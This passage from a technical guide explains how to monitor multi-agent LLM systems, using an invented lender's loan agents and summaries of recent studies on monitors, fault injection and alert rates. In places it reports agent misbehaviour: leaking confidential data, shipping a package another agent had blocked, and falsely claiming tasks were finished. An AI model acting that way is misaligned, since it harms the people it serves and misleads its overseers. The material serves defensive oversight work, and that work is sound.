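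Another check measures how much today's results overlap with a baseline. If three of today's five results were also in the baseline's top five, the overlap is 60%. Some tools instead report the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared results by the number of distinct results across both lists. Here that is 3/7, or 43%, so the two measures need different alarm thresholds. If the collection hasn't changed, the overlap should be 100%. After the collection has grown by a quarter, 80% is normal, but a fall to about half could mean that someone has replaced the embedding model. High overlap does not prove that a search is safe, because a search that returns 19 of the baseline's 20 results has 95% overlap even if the missing result is the court notice.

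The age of an index shows whether it is still receiving updates. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, recommends reporting the time of the last successful update and any errors along with the number of the latest change, because an unchanged number could mean either that nothing has changed or that updates have stopped. It also sets a sensible rule for when an index's freshness isn't known: "Unknown freshness must not default to latest."

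To check that the agents use the same version of each rule passage, the system includes the version of every passage in each hand-off, and a program compares them across the agents. The system must therefore record which passages each agent retrieved. The last check is whether each cited passage supports the claim in the report. This can catch an answer that contradicts its source or drops a caveat. FINOS's *RAG grounding failures*, an entry in a catalogue of risks for financial firms, describes both faults.

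With invented results, the checks on the debt rule might look like this in early October:

| Check | Update failed; index holds only version 3 | Index holds both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Test query for the new limit | Alarm: version 4 missing | Passes: version 4 comes first |
| Overlap with September's top 5 | Passes: 5 of 5 | Passes: 4 of 5, normal after an update |
| Index age | Alarm: last update on 29 September | Passes |
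| Version agreement | Passes: both agents used version 3 | Alarm: limit from version 4, income from version 3 |
| Support for cited claims | Passes | Passes |

The support check passes in both columns because each passage contains what the report cites. The overlap check passes too, although a perfect score just after a rule change should make the lender suspicious.

After a version alarm, the harness should hold the report and rerun the file with the version that applied on the date of the application. If the dates are missing, a person has to decide. Shen and colleagues built a filter that, in an early version, used the order of the results to guess which policy was newer. With one memory system, it removed the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the share of forbidden actions rose from 0% to 100%.

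### Freezing the index or updating it

A frozen index returns the same passages for the same query, so the test results still apply and an investigator can repeat a run. But its content goes out of date. If the lender froze the manual for a month and a rule changed halfway through, the agents would apply the old rule to about 5,000 files. Nightly updates would reduce that to at most about 330 files, but any update could push a needed passage below the cutoff.

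The lender can combine the two for the manual. It prepares each new version as a complete index, runs the test queries on it, and starts using it for new files on the day the rules take effect. Files already in progress keep the version they started with if it still applies to them. The lender holds new files if the new index fails its tests or the change still needs a new approval.

Keeping one view of the data for a whole task need not be slow. Qiu and Chen kept one view for the length of each search in a second memory system, which removed the mismatches in all ten test pairs and raised the 95th-percentile search time from 19 to 29 milliseconds. Their test collections were small, so the lender would have to measure the delay on its own collections.

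The lender should not freeze information about the applicant, because a bankruptcy the court registered yesterday has to count today. It should build the index for each file when the run starts and query the court register again before releasing the report. If the applicant uploads another document in the meantime, the lender has to rerun the search on the complete file.

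## Placing monitors across the agents

The invented lender's system calculated a debt limit of 1,800 euros, which appears in no version of the manual, although each agent had quoted a real rule correctly. Separate monitors on the retrieval agent and the analysis agent would have detected no fault, because the error lay in combining the two rules. Other faults show up only in the order of a run's steps or in a comparison of hundreds of runs. The lender therefore has to decide where in the system to put its checks for context, volume and retrieval.

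### Disagreements between agents

MAST, a taxonomy published in 2025, sorted multi-agent system failures into 14 types. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) reports that the current version of MAST attributes 44.2% of failures to system design, 32.3% to misalignment between agents and 23.5% to task verification.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with newer models and found no case in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to check what another agent had told it. Such checks happened only where the software forced them, for example by comparing two results automatically. In one run, the lead agent's antitrust report listed an expert's report as "not provided", although another agent had it and the lead agent had never asked for it. A final score can hide such faults. Two agents negotiated a $24,000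 settlement that passed all ten checks on the outcome, although one of them had disclosed confidential information during the negotiation.

The agents in that study worked for different people or companies and kept their files separate, while the lender's four agents work for one employer. The study also relied on automated tagging to search the runs, so it may have missed an occasional check. Even so, the lender has no good reason to expect its report agent to question a document list from the intake agent.

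### Checking less in a team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether agents check less when they share responsibility. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases in the test set cost at least $1,445 per patient. The share of cases caught therefore showed how far the builders had favoured safety over cost.

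Either a single agent or a team of one project manager and eight programmers built the program, with all agents running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's results as a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

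To explain the sepsis gap, the study used a language model to check whether any agent in each transcript had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for the three behaviours. The checking model was shown how each run ended, which may have strengthened the link between behaviours and scores, although it had to quote evidence for each judgement. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

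Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did adding a group chat. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. The specification alone did not make the teams test more. All the models came from Anthropic, and the main tasks involved writing software, so the size of the effect in document processing is unknown. For the lender, the results suggest that making one monitor responsible for the complete file would work better than asking each agent to look for the others' mistakes.

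### Four positions

A monitor can sit at a hand-off, follow one whole run, compare many runs, or check an action just before it takes effect. The table shows what each position offers in the loan system.

| Position | Can detect | Cannot detect | Time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off | A changed applicant number, a missing field, an amount over a limit | A fault that no rule describes, or steps in the wrong order | Before the next agent reads the data |
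| One whole run | A missing, late or repeated step | A gradual change over weeks | During the run |
| Many runs | A shift in the share of refusals, tool calls or court records found | One omitted document in one file | After some reports have gone out |
| Before an action | An approval whose facts have since changed | A change that nobody has recorded yet | Just before the letter or payment goes out |

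### Contract checks at a hand-off

Maat, the system Elina describes, checks each hand-off against a contract, a versioned set of rules about what the workflow may do. In her simplest example, a pricing agent passes on an invoice with a 40% discount, although the customer's agreement allows only 10%. The invoice would pass a format check because its data are correctly formatted and its arithmetic is right, but the contract check stops the hand-off before the invoicing agent reads it. Other rules require an identity to stay the same from agent to agent, or an insurance payout to match the amount the policy provides. The check uses no language model, so the same hand-off always gets the same verdict.

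The lender's contract could require that the applicant's number never changes, that the total debt equals the sum of the listed debts, and that every rule passage comes from the same version of the manual. The last requirement would have blocked the 1,800-euro limit.

Elina tested Maat in 522 trials of six simulated workflows with errors planted in the data. Each workflow had 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first version of the paper reported better results in all six workflows. An audit after publication found that the scoring in three of them had credited any early halt as a prevented error, even if the work was correct. A manual review of all 94 halts then found that 45 had stopped a planted error and 13 had stopped an unplanted one. One was a justified request for help, and 35 (37%) were false alarms.

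The corrected results depend on how one counts the halts that the scoring could not trace to a verified error:

| Workflow | Halts | Untraced halts | Change in score without untraced halts | Change if untraced halts count as failed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales, lead to invoice | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 16 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 6 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
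| Analysis of company processes | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance claims | 22 | 8 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

The fourth column overstates the value of Maat's checks because it leaves out the runs in which they did the most harm. For hospital triage, it includes only 9 of 25 pairs of runs. The last column understates their value for a lender that sends halted files to a loan officer, who can release a correct file after reading it. The value of the checks lies between the two columns and depends mostly on how much work a false halt causes.

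Of the 35 false alarms, 22 occurred because failures counted in earlier trials had switched the checks to their strictest level, at which they looked for source information in the wrong place. Another eight occurred because the checks treated a correct empty answer, such as a patient with no allergies, as missing data. The lender would have the same problem with bankruptcies, because "none found" is the right answer for most applicants but is also what a broken search returns. A rule can distinguish the two only if the hand-off includes evidence of the search, such as the time of the query, the name searched and the number of documents covered.

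Contract checks detect only violations of rules that someone has written, so a false statement that breaks no rule passes. They also add little where agents can reread the original material, which is how Elina explains the flat result in software development. Elina works for the company that develops Maat, and Maat's engine is proprietary. She has tested the corrections to the faulty checks only by replaying saved outputs.

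### Rules over a whole run

Some violations consist of steps that are each permitted. An agent may read a customer database and may send email, but reading confidential records and then emailing an outsider could be a data leak. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose checking each planned step against the path that led to it. Their policy is a function

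π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where *A* is the agent, *P* the steps it has taken so far, *s*\* the step it wants to take next and Σ a shared record of relevant facts from all agents. The result is the probability that the step would break the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of step, so it cannot take account of what happened earlier.

The lender could use this approach for documents that arrive late. Suppose the rule is that the report agent may release a recommendation only if the latest completed search of the file began after the last upload, and the latest completed analysis began after that search ended. Let *u* be the time of the last upload, *b* and *e* the beginning and end of the search, and *a* the beginning of the analysis. When the report agent proposes a release, the policy returns 0 if *u* < *b* and *e* < *a*, and 1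 otherwise. An invented run breaks the rule:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Intake agent lists 38 documents |
| 10:03 to 10:05 | Retrieval agent searches the file |
| 10:06 | Applicant uploads document 39, a court notice |
| 10:07 to 10:11 | Analysis agent weighs the passages |
| 10:12 | Report agent proposes to release an approval |

Each agent received everything the previous one had, so every hand-off is complete. But the upload at 10:06 came after the search began at 10:03, so the policy returns 1 and the harness starts a new search. The monitor needs to store only four timestamps for each file, not the whole history. It also needs the shared record, because the upload is not one of the report agent's own steps.

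*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework developed at Barclays, expresses such rules as finite-state machines, which move between a few defined states as events arrive. In the paper's example, a bank transfer puts the machine into a "pending approval" state, and the machine reports a violation if a manager doesn't approve the transfer within 60 seconds. MI9 keeps a separate machine for each agent. The lender would need one for each loan file instead, because its rule involves three agents and an applicant. The paper also states that events arriving out of order can cause missed violations but never false alarms. That cannot be true for a rule with a deadline, because an approval given in time but logged late looks the same as no approval.

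Kaptein and colleagues combine several policies by calculating the probability that the step breaks at least one, 1 − ∏(1 − π). They warn that many low scores can add up to a block that no single policy would justify. For example, 20 policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so a fact that triggers several policies is counted more than once. The lender can avoid both problems by using rules that return only 0 or 1. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing an engine of this kind.

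### Comparing many runs

If the connection to the court register fails silently, each file still looks normal, but the fault is detectable across many files. Suppose that 4% of applicants have a court record and the lender handles 450 files a day. The chance that a day's applicants include nobody with a court record is 0.96^450, or about one in 100 million, so a monitor that counts court records across all runs would reveal the fault within a day.

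Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, compared monitors that work within a single run with monitors that work across runs, using an unfinished auditing system. They created 120 synthetic bundles of ten financial documents each. One hundred of the bundles contained a planted error and also had a clean version, for a total of 220 runs. The system had two known defects. The step that extracted data treated every document as an invoice, and the step that compared documents received nothing to compare.

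| Monitor | Low-severity findings | Critical findings |
|---|---|---|
| Within one run | 10,136 | 0 |
| Across runs | 74 | 23 |
| Documents expected against documents processed | 0 | 220 |
| Total | 10,210 | 243 |

Fixed rules sent the 10,210 low-severity findings to automated tracking and the 243 critical ones to people, a 43-fold reduction in what people had to read. However, 220 of the critical findings (the third row) came from a fault in the test software, which counted hidden files created by macOS and so expected 20 documents instead of ten. The other 23 came from one monitor that compared how completely the system had extracted data in different runs. In practice, the monitor that produced a finding determined its severity, so the sorting did not test whether the system could judge how serious a particular finding was.

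The monitors could not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones. The system misread nearly every document in the same way, with or without an error, which hid any effect the errors might have had. Boston and colleagues conclude that operators should check the connections between components for faults before trying to detect errors in single tasks. They add that a defect affecting only some inputs, such as truncation of long documents, would hide errors only in those inputs. The lender's faults are of this kind, so its monitors could still work well on small files.

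Most of the low-severity findings, 10,057 of them, occurred because the system was reading other documents as invoices. Each looked minor, and the fixed rules sent them all to automated tracking, but together they revealed one of the defects that kept the system from detecting any planted error. The lender should therefore group findings by cause and rate each group as a whole. A low-severity finding that appears in every run should go to a person once.

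How a monitor calculates its baseline also affects what it can detect. Boston and colleagues flagged a document if it was more than a set number of standard deviations from its run's average, usually two, but three for measures of time. With ten documents, none can be more than three standard deviations from an average that includes it, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. One monitor used the threshold of three within single runs and reported nothing in any of the 220 runs. For comparisons across runs, they avoided this problem by leaving the run being checked out of the average. But if a fault affects every run, the average of the other runs reflects it too. The lender should therefore also compare live runs with its certification runs for files of the same size.

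### Re-checking an approval before acting on it

An approval that was correct when given can be wrong by the time the system acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 and approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior reviewer. The original approval is still on file, so a monitor that checks only whether an approval exists would let the payment through.

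The proposed remedy is to store, with each approval, every fact and rule version it relied on. For a loan, these might include the applicant's income, debts, court record and the version of the manual, but not a telephone number. When one of these changes, the software cancels the permission to act and evaluates the case again. The old permission stays cancelled even if the value later returns to what it was. Just before the payment, the software checks again that the permission is current, and it must not let any new event in between that check and the payment.

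Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases that they had written themselves, 27 with a failure and 15 without. A program replayed each case as a fixed sequence of events, with no language model involved. They compared the design with a system that checked each action once and never again:

| Measure | Checked once | Re-checked after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals found | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
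| Harmful effects among actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Actions sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The software held 14 of the 15 affected actions. In the remaining case, the facts changed after the action had started but before it took effect, so the software had to compensate afterwards. The comparison shows that the design works as specified, but the simpler system could not have found an outdated approval because it never rechecked. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that checking the current facts just before each action would catch many of the same cases. Two of them use runctrl.ai addresses, which suggests a commercial interest in such controls.

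The lender would already catch a new bankruptcy when it queries the court register before release. A stored list of facts helps when a change breaks no fixed rule but could have led a person to decide differently. Suppose a loan officer approved a loan because the employer had confirmed the applicant's overtime, and the employer then withdrew the confirmation. The remaining income might still satisfy every limit in the manual, but the officer should see the file again.

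In a test with 10 to 20 irrelevant events per case, a version that reacted to any change in the case made 74 new evaluations and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily, while the version that watched only the listed facts did neither. But if the list omits a fact that mattered, an outdated approval stays valid.

### Choosing a response

A monitor can record a finding, warn someone while the run continues, pause the run until a condition is met, route the file to a person, or stop the run. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends basing the strength of the controls on the stakes of the agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Access to sensitive financial data counts as high stakes. Payments, deletions and sent messages are irreversible, whereas work in a test environment can be undone.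 Memory that lasts between sessions and a free choice of tools make failures harder to notice, so agents with these features need checks at several points.

The stakes are high for every loan file, so the lender's response depends mainly on reversibility. A draft report can be rewritten at little cost, but a refusal letter or a payment cannot be taken back. Refusals need the same checks as approvals, because an applicant who is refused over a co-applicant's debt is harmed too, and the lender may never find out. The lender might choose these responses:

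| Finding | While the report is a draft | Before a letter or payment goes out |
|---|---|---|
| More tool calls than usual for the file's size | Record | Warn |
| A passage may not support the claim that cites it | Warn, and mark the claim | Route to a loan officer |
| A document is missing from a hand-off | Pause, and rerun from the document store | Pause, and rerun from the document store |
| Two versions of the manual in one file | Pause, and rerun with the correct version | Pause, and rerun with the correct version |
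| The applicant's number has changed | Stop | Stop |
| A fact behind an approval has changed | Does not apply | Pause, and route to a loan officer |

In a similar approach by Bhadane and colleagues, an action whose assessment is uncertain may continue under observation if it is reversible, but is sent to a person if it is irreversible. When evidence is missing or the action is forbidden, the response is the same whether or not the action is reversible.

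A monitor can pause or stop an action only if it controls whether the action is carried out. In one of the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, an agent responsible for security marked a malicious software package as blocked, but the agent responsible for releases shipped it anyway. In the loan system, the program that releases letters and payments should itself hold the necessary credentials and refuse any request that lacks a current permission. A run can continue after a refusal. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports military and medical simulations in which four out of five episodes where the monitor refused a step still reached a permitted outcome.

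New rules should at first only record the files they would stop, without stopping them. Elina recommends this, as do Kaptein and colleagues, because it shows a rule's effect before the rule blocks anything. The lender must also decide what happens when a monitor is unavailable. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the system should then block actions by default wherever regulation requires the control. For the lender, finished reports would wait in a queue until the monitor is running again.

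### Delay and cost against late detection

Fixed rules add almost no delay. Kekatos and colleagues found that their checks took microseconds per event, while a call to a language model usually takes seconds. Monitors that use language models cost more. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a poorly adjusted monitor can overwhelm the people who have to respond.

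Halting a run early can save money because the later agents don't have to run. In Elina's corrected results, the cost of model calls fell by 53% for insurance claims and 47% for business sales, but hardly changed for software development. The first version of the results overstated the savings because it included money saved by halting correct work.

Suppose a failure costs the lender an average of 8,000 euros. A court register query that costs 0.50 euros per file pays for itself if it prevents one failure in 16,000 files. If reading a whole file takes a loan officer an hour and costs 40 euros, it has to prevent one failure in 200. The 300 clean certification files do not show whether full readings would prevent that many, because they are compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 1%. The lender can therefore afford fixed rules at every hand-off and a register query before every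 release, but should reserve full readings for files outside the certified limits and files that a monitor has flagged.

Comparisons across runs use few resources per file but detect faults late. With weekly comparisons, a fault that begins just after one comparison can affect about 2,300 files before the next. Daily comparisons reduce that to about 450, but a fault that affects few files may take longer to show because each day's sample is smaller. The lender can run both and set the daily comparison to react only to large changes.

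## Testing whether the monitors catch failures

The lender's monitors, like its agents, can fail without anyone noticing. A broken check raises no alarms, so when a month passes without any, the lender cannot tell whether the check is broken or there were no failures to catch.

### A system with 827 checks

Wu recorded how the monitors of a live personal assistant performed between April and June 2026. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs that gather information, pass it to language models and send the results to one user. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 unit tests, each checking a small piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with written rules. Even so, 22 incidents over eight weeks went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days.

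One incident began with a malformed character in a collection of about 290 notes. The character cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an error. The job's logging code wrote the error to the channel for results, so the error text ended up in the store meant for findings from the notes. The next step prompted the model to find connections between topics in that store. The model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" based on the error messages (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. The most important repair was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

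People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or a message was missing. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents to see how much the governance checks had helped. The checks had prevented none of them, although they could have given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a recurrence in 13 cases (87%). In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of fault.

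The figure of zero makes the checks look weaker than they were, because the review covered only silent incidents, and a fault that a check caught at once never became one. Wu makes this point about the unit tests, and it applies here too. The 87% is the operators' own assessment of their repairs. The study covers only one system, and its owner classified the incidents with an AI assistant that helps run it. Nobody independently checked the classifications. The study also omits failures that nobody has found yet, which may include those that stayed silent longest. For the lender, the 70% is probably too optimistic, because a reader can see that a digest is shallow but not that a report omits a court notice.

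### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a known fault on purpose to see whether the right monitor fires, and how soon. The lender can truncate a document listing, delete a lending rule from an agent's context, serve an outdated index or drop a hand-off. It should run these tests in a copy of the system that cannot send letters or payments.

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, define what counts as passing such a test. If a fault occurs at step *t*, a monitor must detect it by step *t* + *w*, and the system must respond within a further *w*′ steps. The final output must also satisfy every rule that applies to it. The containment rate is the share of injected faults that meet all three conditions. The framework injects faults into outside services, retrieval and shared memory, and compares the results with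 fault-free runs. The paper proposes a method but reports no experimental results, so each operator has to choose *w* and *w*′. For the lender, a natural deadline is just before the next agent reads the data.

Testing whether a monitor catches dropped hand-offs requires a tool that can interfere with messages between agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one that stores matching traces of runs with and without the fault, but users have to compare the traces themselves.

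The lender's results might look like this, with invented values and 20 runs per row:

| Injected fault | Monitor that should fire | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing cut after document 60 | Count against the document store | Before the retrieval agent starts | Caught in 20 |
| Rule LR-4 deleted during compaction | Hash check | Before the analysis agent's next step | Caught in 20 |
| Index from before the last rule change | Test query for the new rule | Before the first file of the day | Caught in 20 |
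| Retrieval agent's hand-off dropped | Missing hand-off alarm | Before the analysis agent starts | Caught in 13 |
| None | None | None | One false alarm |

In the seven missed runs, the harness replaced the lost message with an empty one, which the monitor accepted as a search that found no matches. Even the rows with 20 catches are compatible with a monitor that misses up to 14% of such faults, by the formula used for the certification test. Repeating an identical cut on the same file adds no evidence if the monitor is a fixed rule, so the lender should vary the file and where the cut falls.

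The test must also confirm that the fault took effect. For example, cutting a listing after document 60 does nothing to a file of 40 documents. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults into 2,100 single-agent runs, but in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Their truncation fault fired in 307 runs and changed nothing in 84 of them.

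Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, first tested the fault injector and confirmed that clean runs contained no injected fault, that each fault fired exactly once, and that a corrupted value kept its original type. Kraishan also found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A single clean run is therefore a poor reference, because a difference from it may be due to chance.

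Tests that contain only crashes and timeouts make monitors look better than they are. In Kraishan's trials, agents reported a problem 91.3% of the time after an explicit error and 58.8% of the time after a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials with no injected fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably not responses to the fault.

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combined a stronger language model with programmed checks. Across all faults, it cut the share of runs in which the agent stated a wrong answer as fact from 17.3% to 10.8%. For truncated and similarly degraded results, the share fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor reviewed a run's steps only after an error appeared. Truncation produces no error, so the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with degraded results.

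In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models as fault detectors on 275 traces from five multi-agent applications. The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, included the right fault among its first three guesses in 24 of 25 cases of tool failure, 4 of 25 cases of corrupted output, and none of the 25 cases in which an oversized response had overfilled an agent's context.

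A smaller model detected oversized responses 55 percentage points more often when it was given a fault-free run of the same input. A simple program that compared output sizes might have done better still, because the study had verified that the output in each of these cases was more than 1.3 times as large as in the fault-free run. The lender has no fault-free run of a live file, so it has to rely on comparison with certification runs of similar size.

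When a monitor misses a failure in a test, the lender needs to know whether the evidence arrived in time. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 runs in which an agent relied on a false value and evidence against it eventually appeared. Only 17 of those runs produced the evidence before the agent first used the value. If the count from the document store arrives after the analysis agent has started, the lender has to move the check. If the count arrives in time and no alarm follows, the lender has to repair the check.

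### How many alerts are real

Suppose 0.5% of the lender's 10,000 monthly files fail, and a monitor catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of the sound files. It then catches 40 of the 50 failures and flags 199 of the 9,950 sound files, so about one in six of its 239 alerts is real.

More generally, if *p* is the share of files that fail, *d* the share of failures caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

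*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When failures are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are real more than catching more failures does. Halving *f* to 1% would raise that share from 17% to 29%, while catching every failure would raise it only to 20%. The share also depends on *p*, which the lender does not know. If only 0.1% of files failed, 4% of the alerts would be real.

The same arithmetic can make a good test score misleading. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, calculates that if 2% of entries were faulty, about 24 of every 25 entries GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a language model acting as judge called 99% of runs failures. Most of its verdicts were correct because about 90% of the runs had failed, but it would flag nearly every file in the loan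 system.

The lender can send a loan officer only the severe alerts, or it can run a second check on every alert. The table is based on the assumptions that 30 of the 40 real alerts and 40 of the 199 false ones concern a decisive fact, such as a bankruptcy, and that the second check confirms 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones.

| Alerts sent to a loan officer | Real | False | Share real | Failures not sent |
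|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 199 | 17% | 10 |
| Severe alerts only | 30 | 40 | 43% | 20 |
| Alerts confirmed by a second check | 36 | 20 | 64% | 14 |

Both methods leave more failures undetected or waiting in a slower queue. The second check also has to use different evidence from the first, such as the stored documents instead of the agents' messages. Asking a language model whether the answer looks right may add little. An early version of the monitor by Kaynar and colleagues worked this way. It raised 118 objections, against 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones.

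*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) explains part of this weakness. When agents claimed to have completed a task but the database showed otherwise, language-model judges tended to believe the agents' confident closing statements. Simple statistical classifiers trained on known failures found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge while flagging the same number of runs. The lender could train such a classifier on its injected faults, but it would first have to check that real failures resemble them.

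False alarms may be affordable. At 40 euros for each file a loan officer reads, checking all 239 alerts costs 9,560 euros a month. This works out to 239 euros for each failure caught, far less than the 8,000 euros assumed earlier as the average cost of a failure. The greater risk is that officers who see five false alarms for every real failure will start closing alerts without reading the file.

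An absence of false alarms can also mean that a monitor is missing failures. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports monitors whose thresholds were set to allow false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs. In 25 of 48 trials, the monitors raised no alerts at all. They sorted runs into only a few risk levels, and more than 10% of successful runs reached the highest one, so even alerting only at that level would have exceeded the limit.

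### When the measurement fails

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title term for a failure during which every measurement in use still looks normal. The blindness is incidental if the available signals could reveal the failure but nobody has built the check, and structural if no available signal could reveal it. The lender's truncated listing is an incidental case, because the document store still holds all 90 documents. Missing a debt that the applicant never disclosed and that appears in no register would be a structural case.

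Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented incidents, of which 19 (53%) were silent. Serious cases are overrepresented in public records, so the percentage is not an estimate for AI systems in general.

A check can pass without testing anything. In Wu's system, 67 governance checks stored their code in a field that the checking program did not read. For months, the program ran an empty instruction for each of them and reported a pass. Wu discovered the fault after deliberately breaking the system to test a new check, which still passed. In another incident, diagnostic tools without the necessary permissions returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Like the lender's searches, the system's monitors should therefore report how many items they examined.

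Graders that see only the output can miss lost data as well as substituted components. In an example from Kaynar and colleagues, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The total was correct for the rows it had, so a check against those rows would pass. The applicant's total debt could be wrong for the same reason.

Thresholds can also create false confidence. Bajaj proposes a budget of one failure per 1,000 requests for credit decisions, with a critical failure counting as three and a high-severity one as two. In the paper's example, one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests use 50% of the budget and trigger a warning. The paper's formula gives 5%, which is too low to trigger any response.

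A more serious problem is that the budget counts only observed failures. Fifty critical omissions in the lender's 10,000 files would exceed the budget 15 times over, but the recorded use would be zero if the monitors missed them all.

Bajaj also recommends a truncation alarm when a context window is more than 85% full, but gives no data to support that figure. In the lender's analysis agent, the alarm would sound at document 54, shortly before compaction after document 57. In a system with a window of a million tokens that compacts at 150,000, it would never sound. It would also miss text that the harness cuts before filling the window, as happened in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* while the window was almost empty.

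The lender's certification tests provide a better basis for a threshold. The analysis agent's context never exceeded 130,000 tokens (65% of its window) in those tests, so anything above that is untested. An alarm at that level still needs to be used with the length checks on tool results.

### What human sampling adds

Wu's operators set aside 30 minutes a week to read the system's output as a user would, and they kept finding faults that the automated checks missed. They also had a language model review each day's output. The model found real faults, including an invented claim, but because it had seen only a sample of the text, it once reported a truncation that had not happened.

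A loan officer at the lender has to read the whole file, not just the reports, and should list the facts that matter before seeing the system's recommendation. At 40 euros a file, reading all 10,000 files would cost 400,000 euros a month, so the lender can afford only a sample.

Random sampling is an expensive way to find rare failures. In the example above, 9,761 files raise no alert, and ten of them contain a failure. Reading 100 of these files at random costs 4,000 euros and has about a 10% chance of finding one of the ten. The average cost is about 39,000 euros per failure found.

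Sampling is much better at revealing common faults that no monitor covers. If a new upload form made one page unreadable in every twentieth file, a random sample of 100 files would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one affected file. Injected faults cannot reveal such a problem, because someone has to think of a fault before injecting it. The lender can improve its chances of finding these faults by sampling more large files and more files from new document sources, but it would then need to correct for the oversampling when estimating the overall failure rate.

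The sample also gives an upper bound on how many failures the monitors miss. If officers read 100 files that raised no alert each month and find no failure in three months, the failure rate among such files is at most about 1%. As in the certification test, the bound is higher if the reader misses failures. To measure how many its officers miss, the lender can copy old files, remove a decisive fact from each report, and mix the copies into the sample. If the officers find eight in ten of these omissions, the bound rises to about 1.25%.

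## Keeping logs from which a failure can be reconstructed

When a loan officer reading the monthly sample finds a report that omits a bankruptcy, the lender knows something went wrong but not where. The applicant may never have uploaded the court notice, a length limit or compaction may have removed it, or a search may have missed it. To find out, someone has to reconstruct the run from its trace, the ordered record of its inputs, tool calls, hand-offs and outputs.

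### What ordinary logs leave out

An ordinary agent log stores the messages between the harness and the model, so it omits anything the harness cut from a tool result before sending it to the model. Running the tool again may not recover the original, because the file or index it reads may have changed.

Logs can also omit part of the exchange with the model. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this in SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked calls that the model had made. These records contained no false information and no sign that anything was missing.

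Other logs rely on the agent's own account of its work. If the intake agent receives an incomplete list of 60 documents and writes that it has listed every document in the file, its statement is an honest mistake.

### What to record for each run

| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
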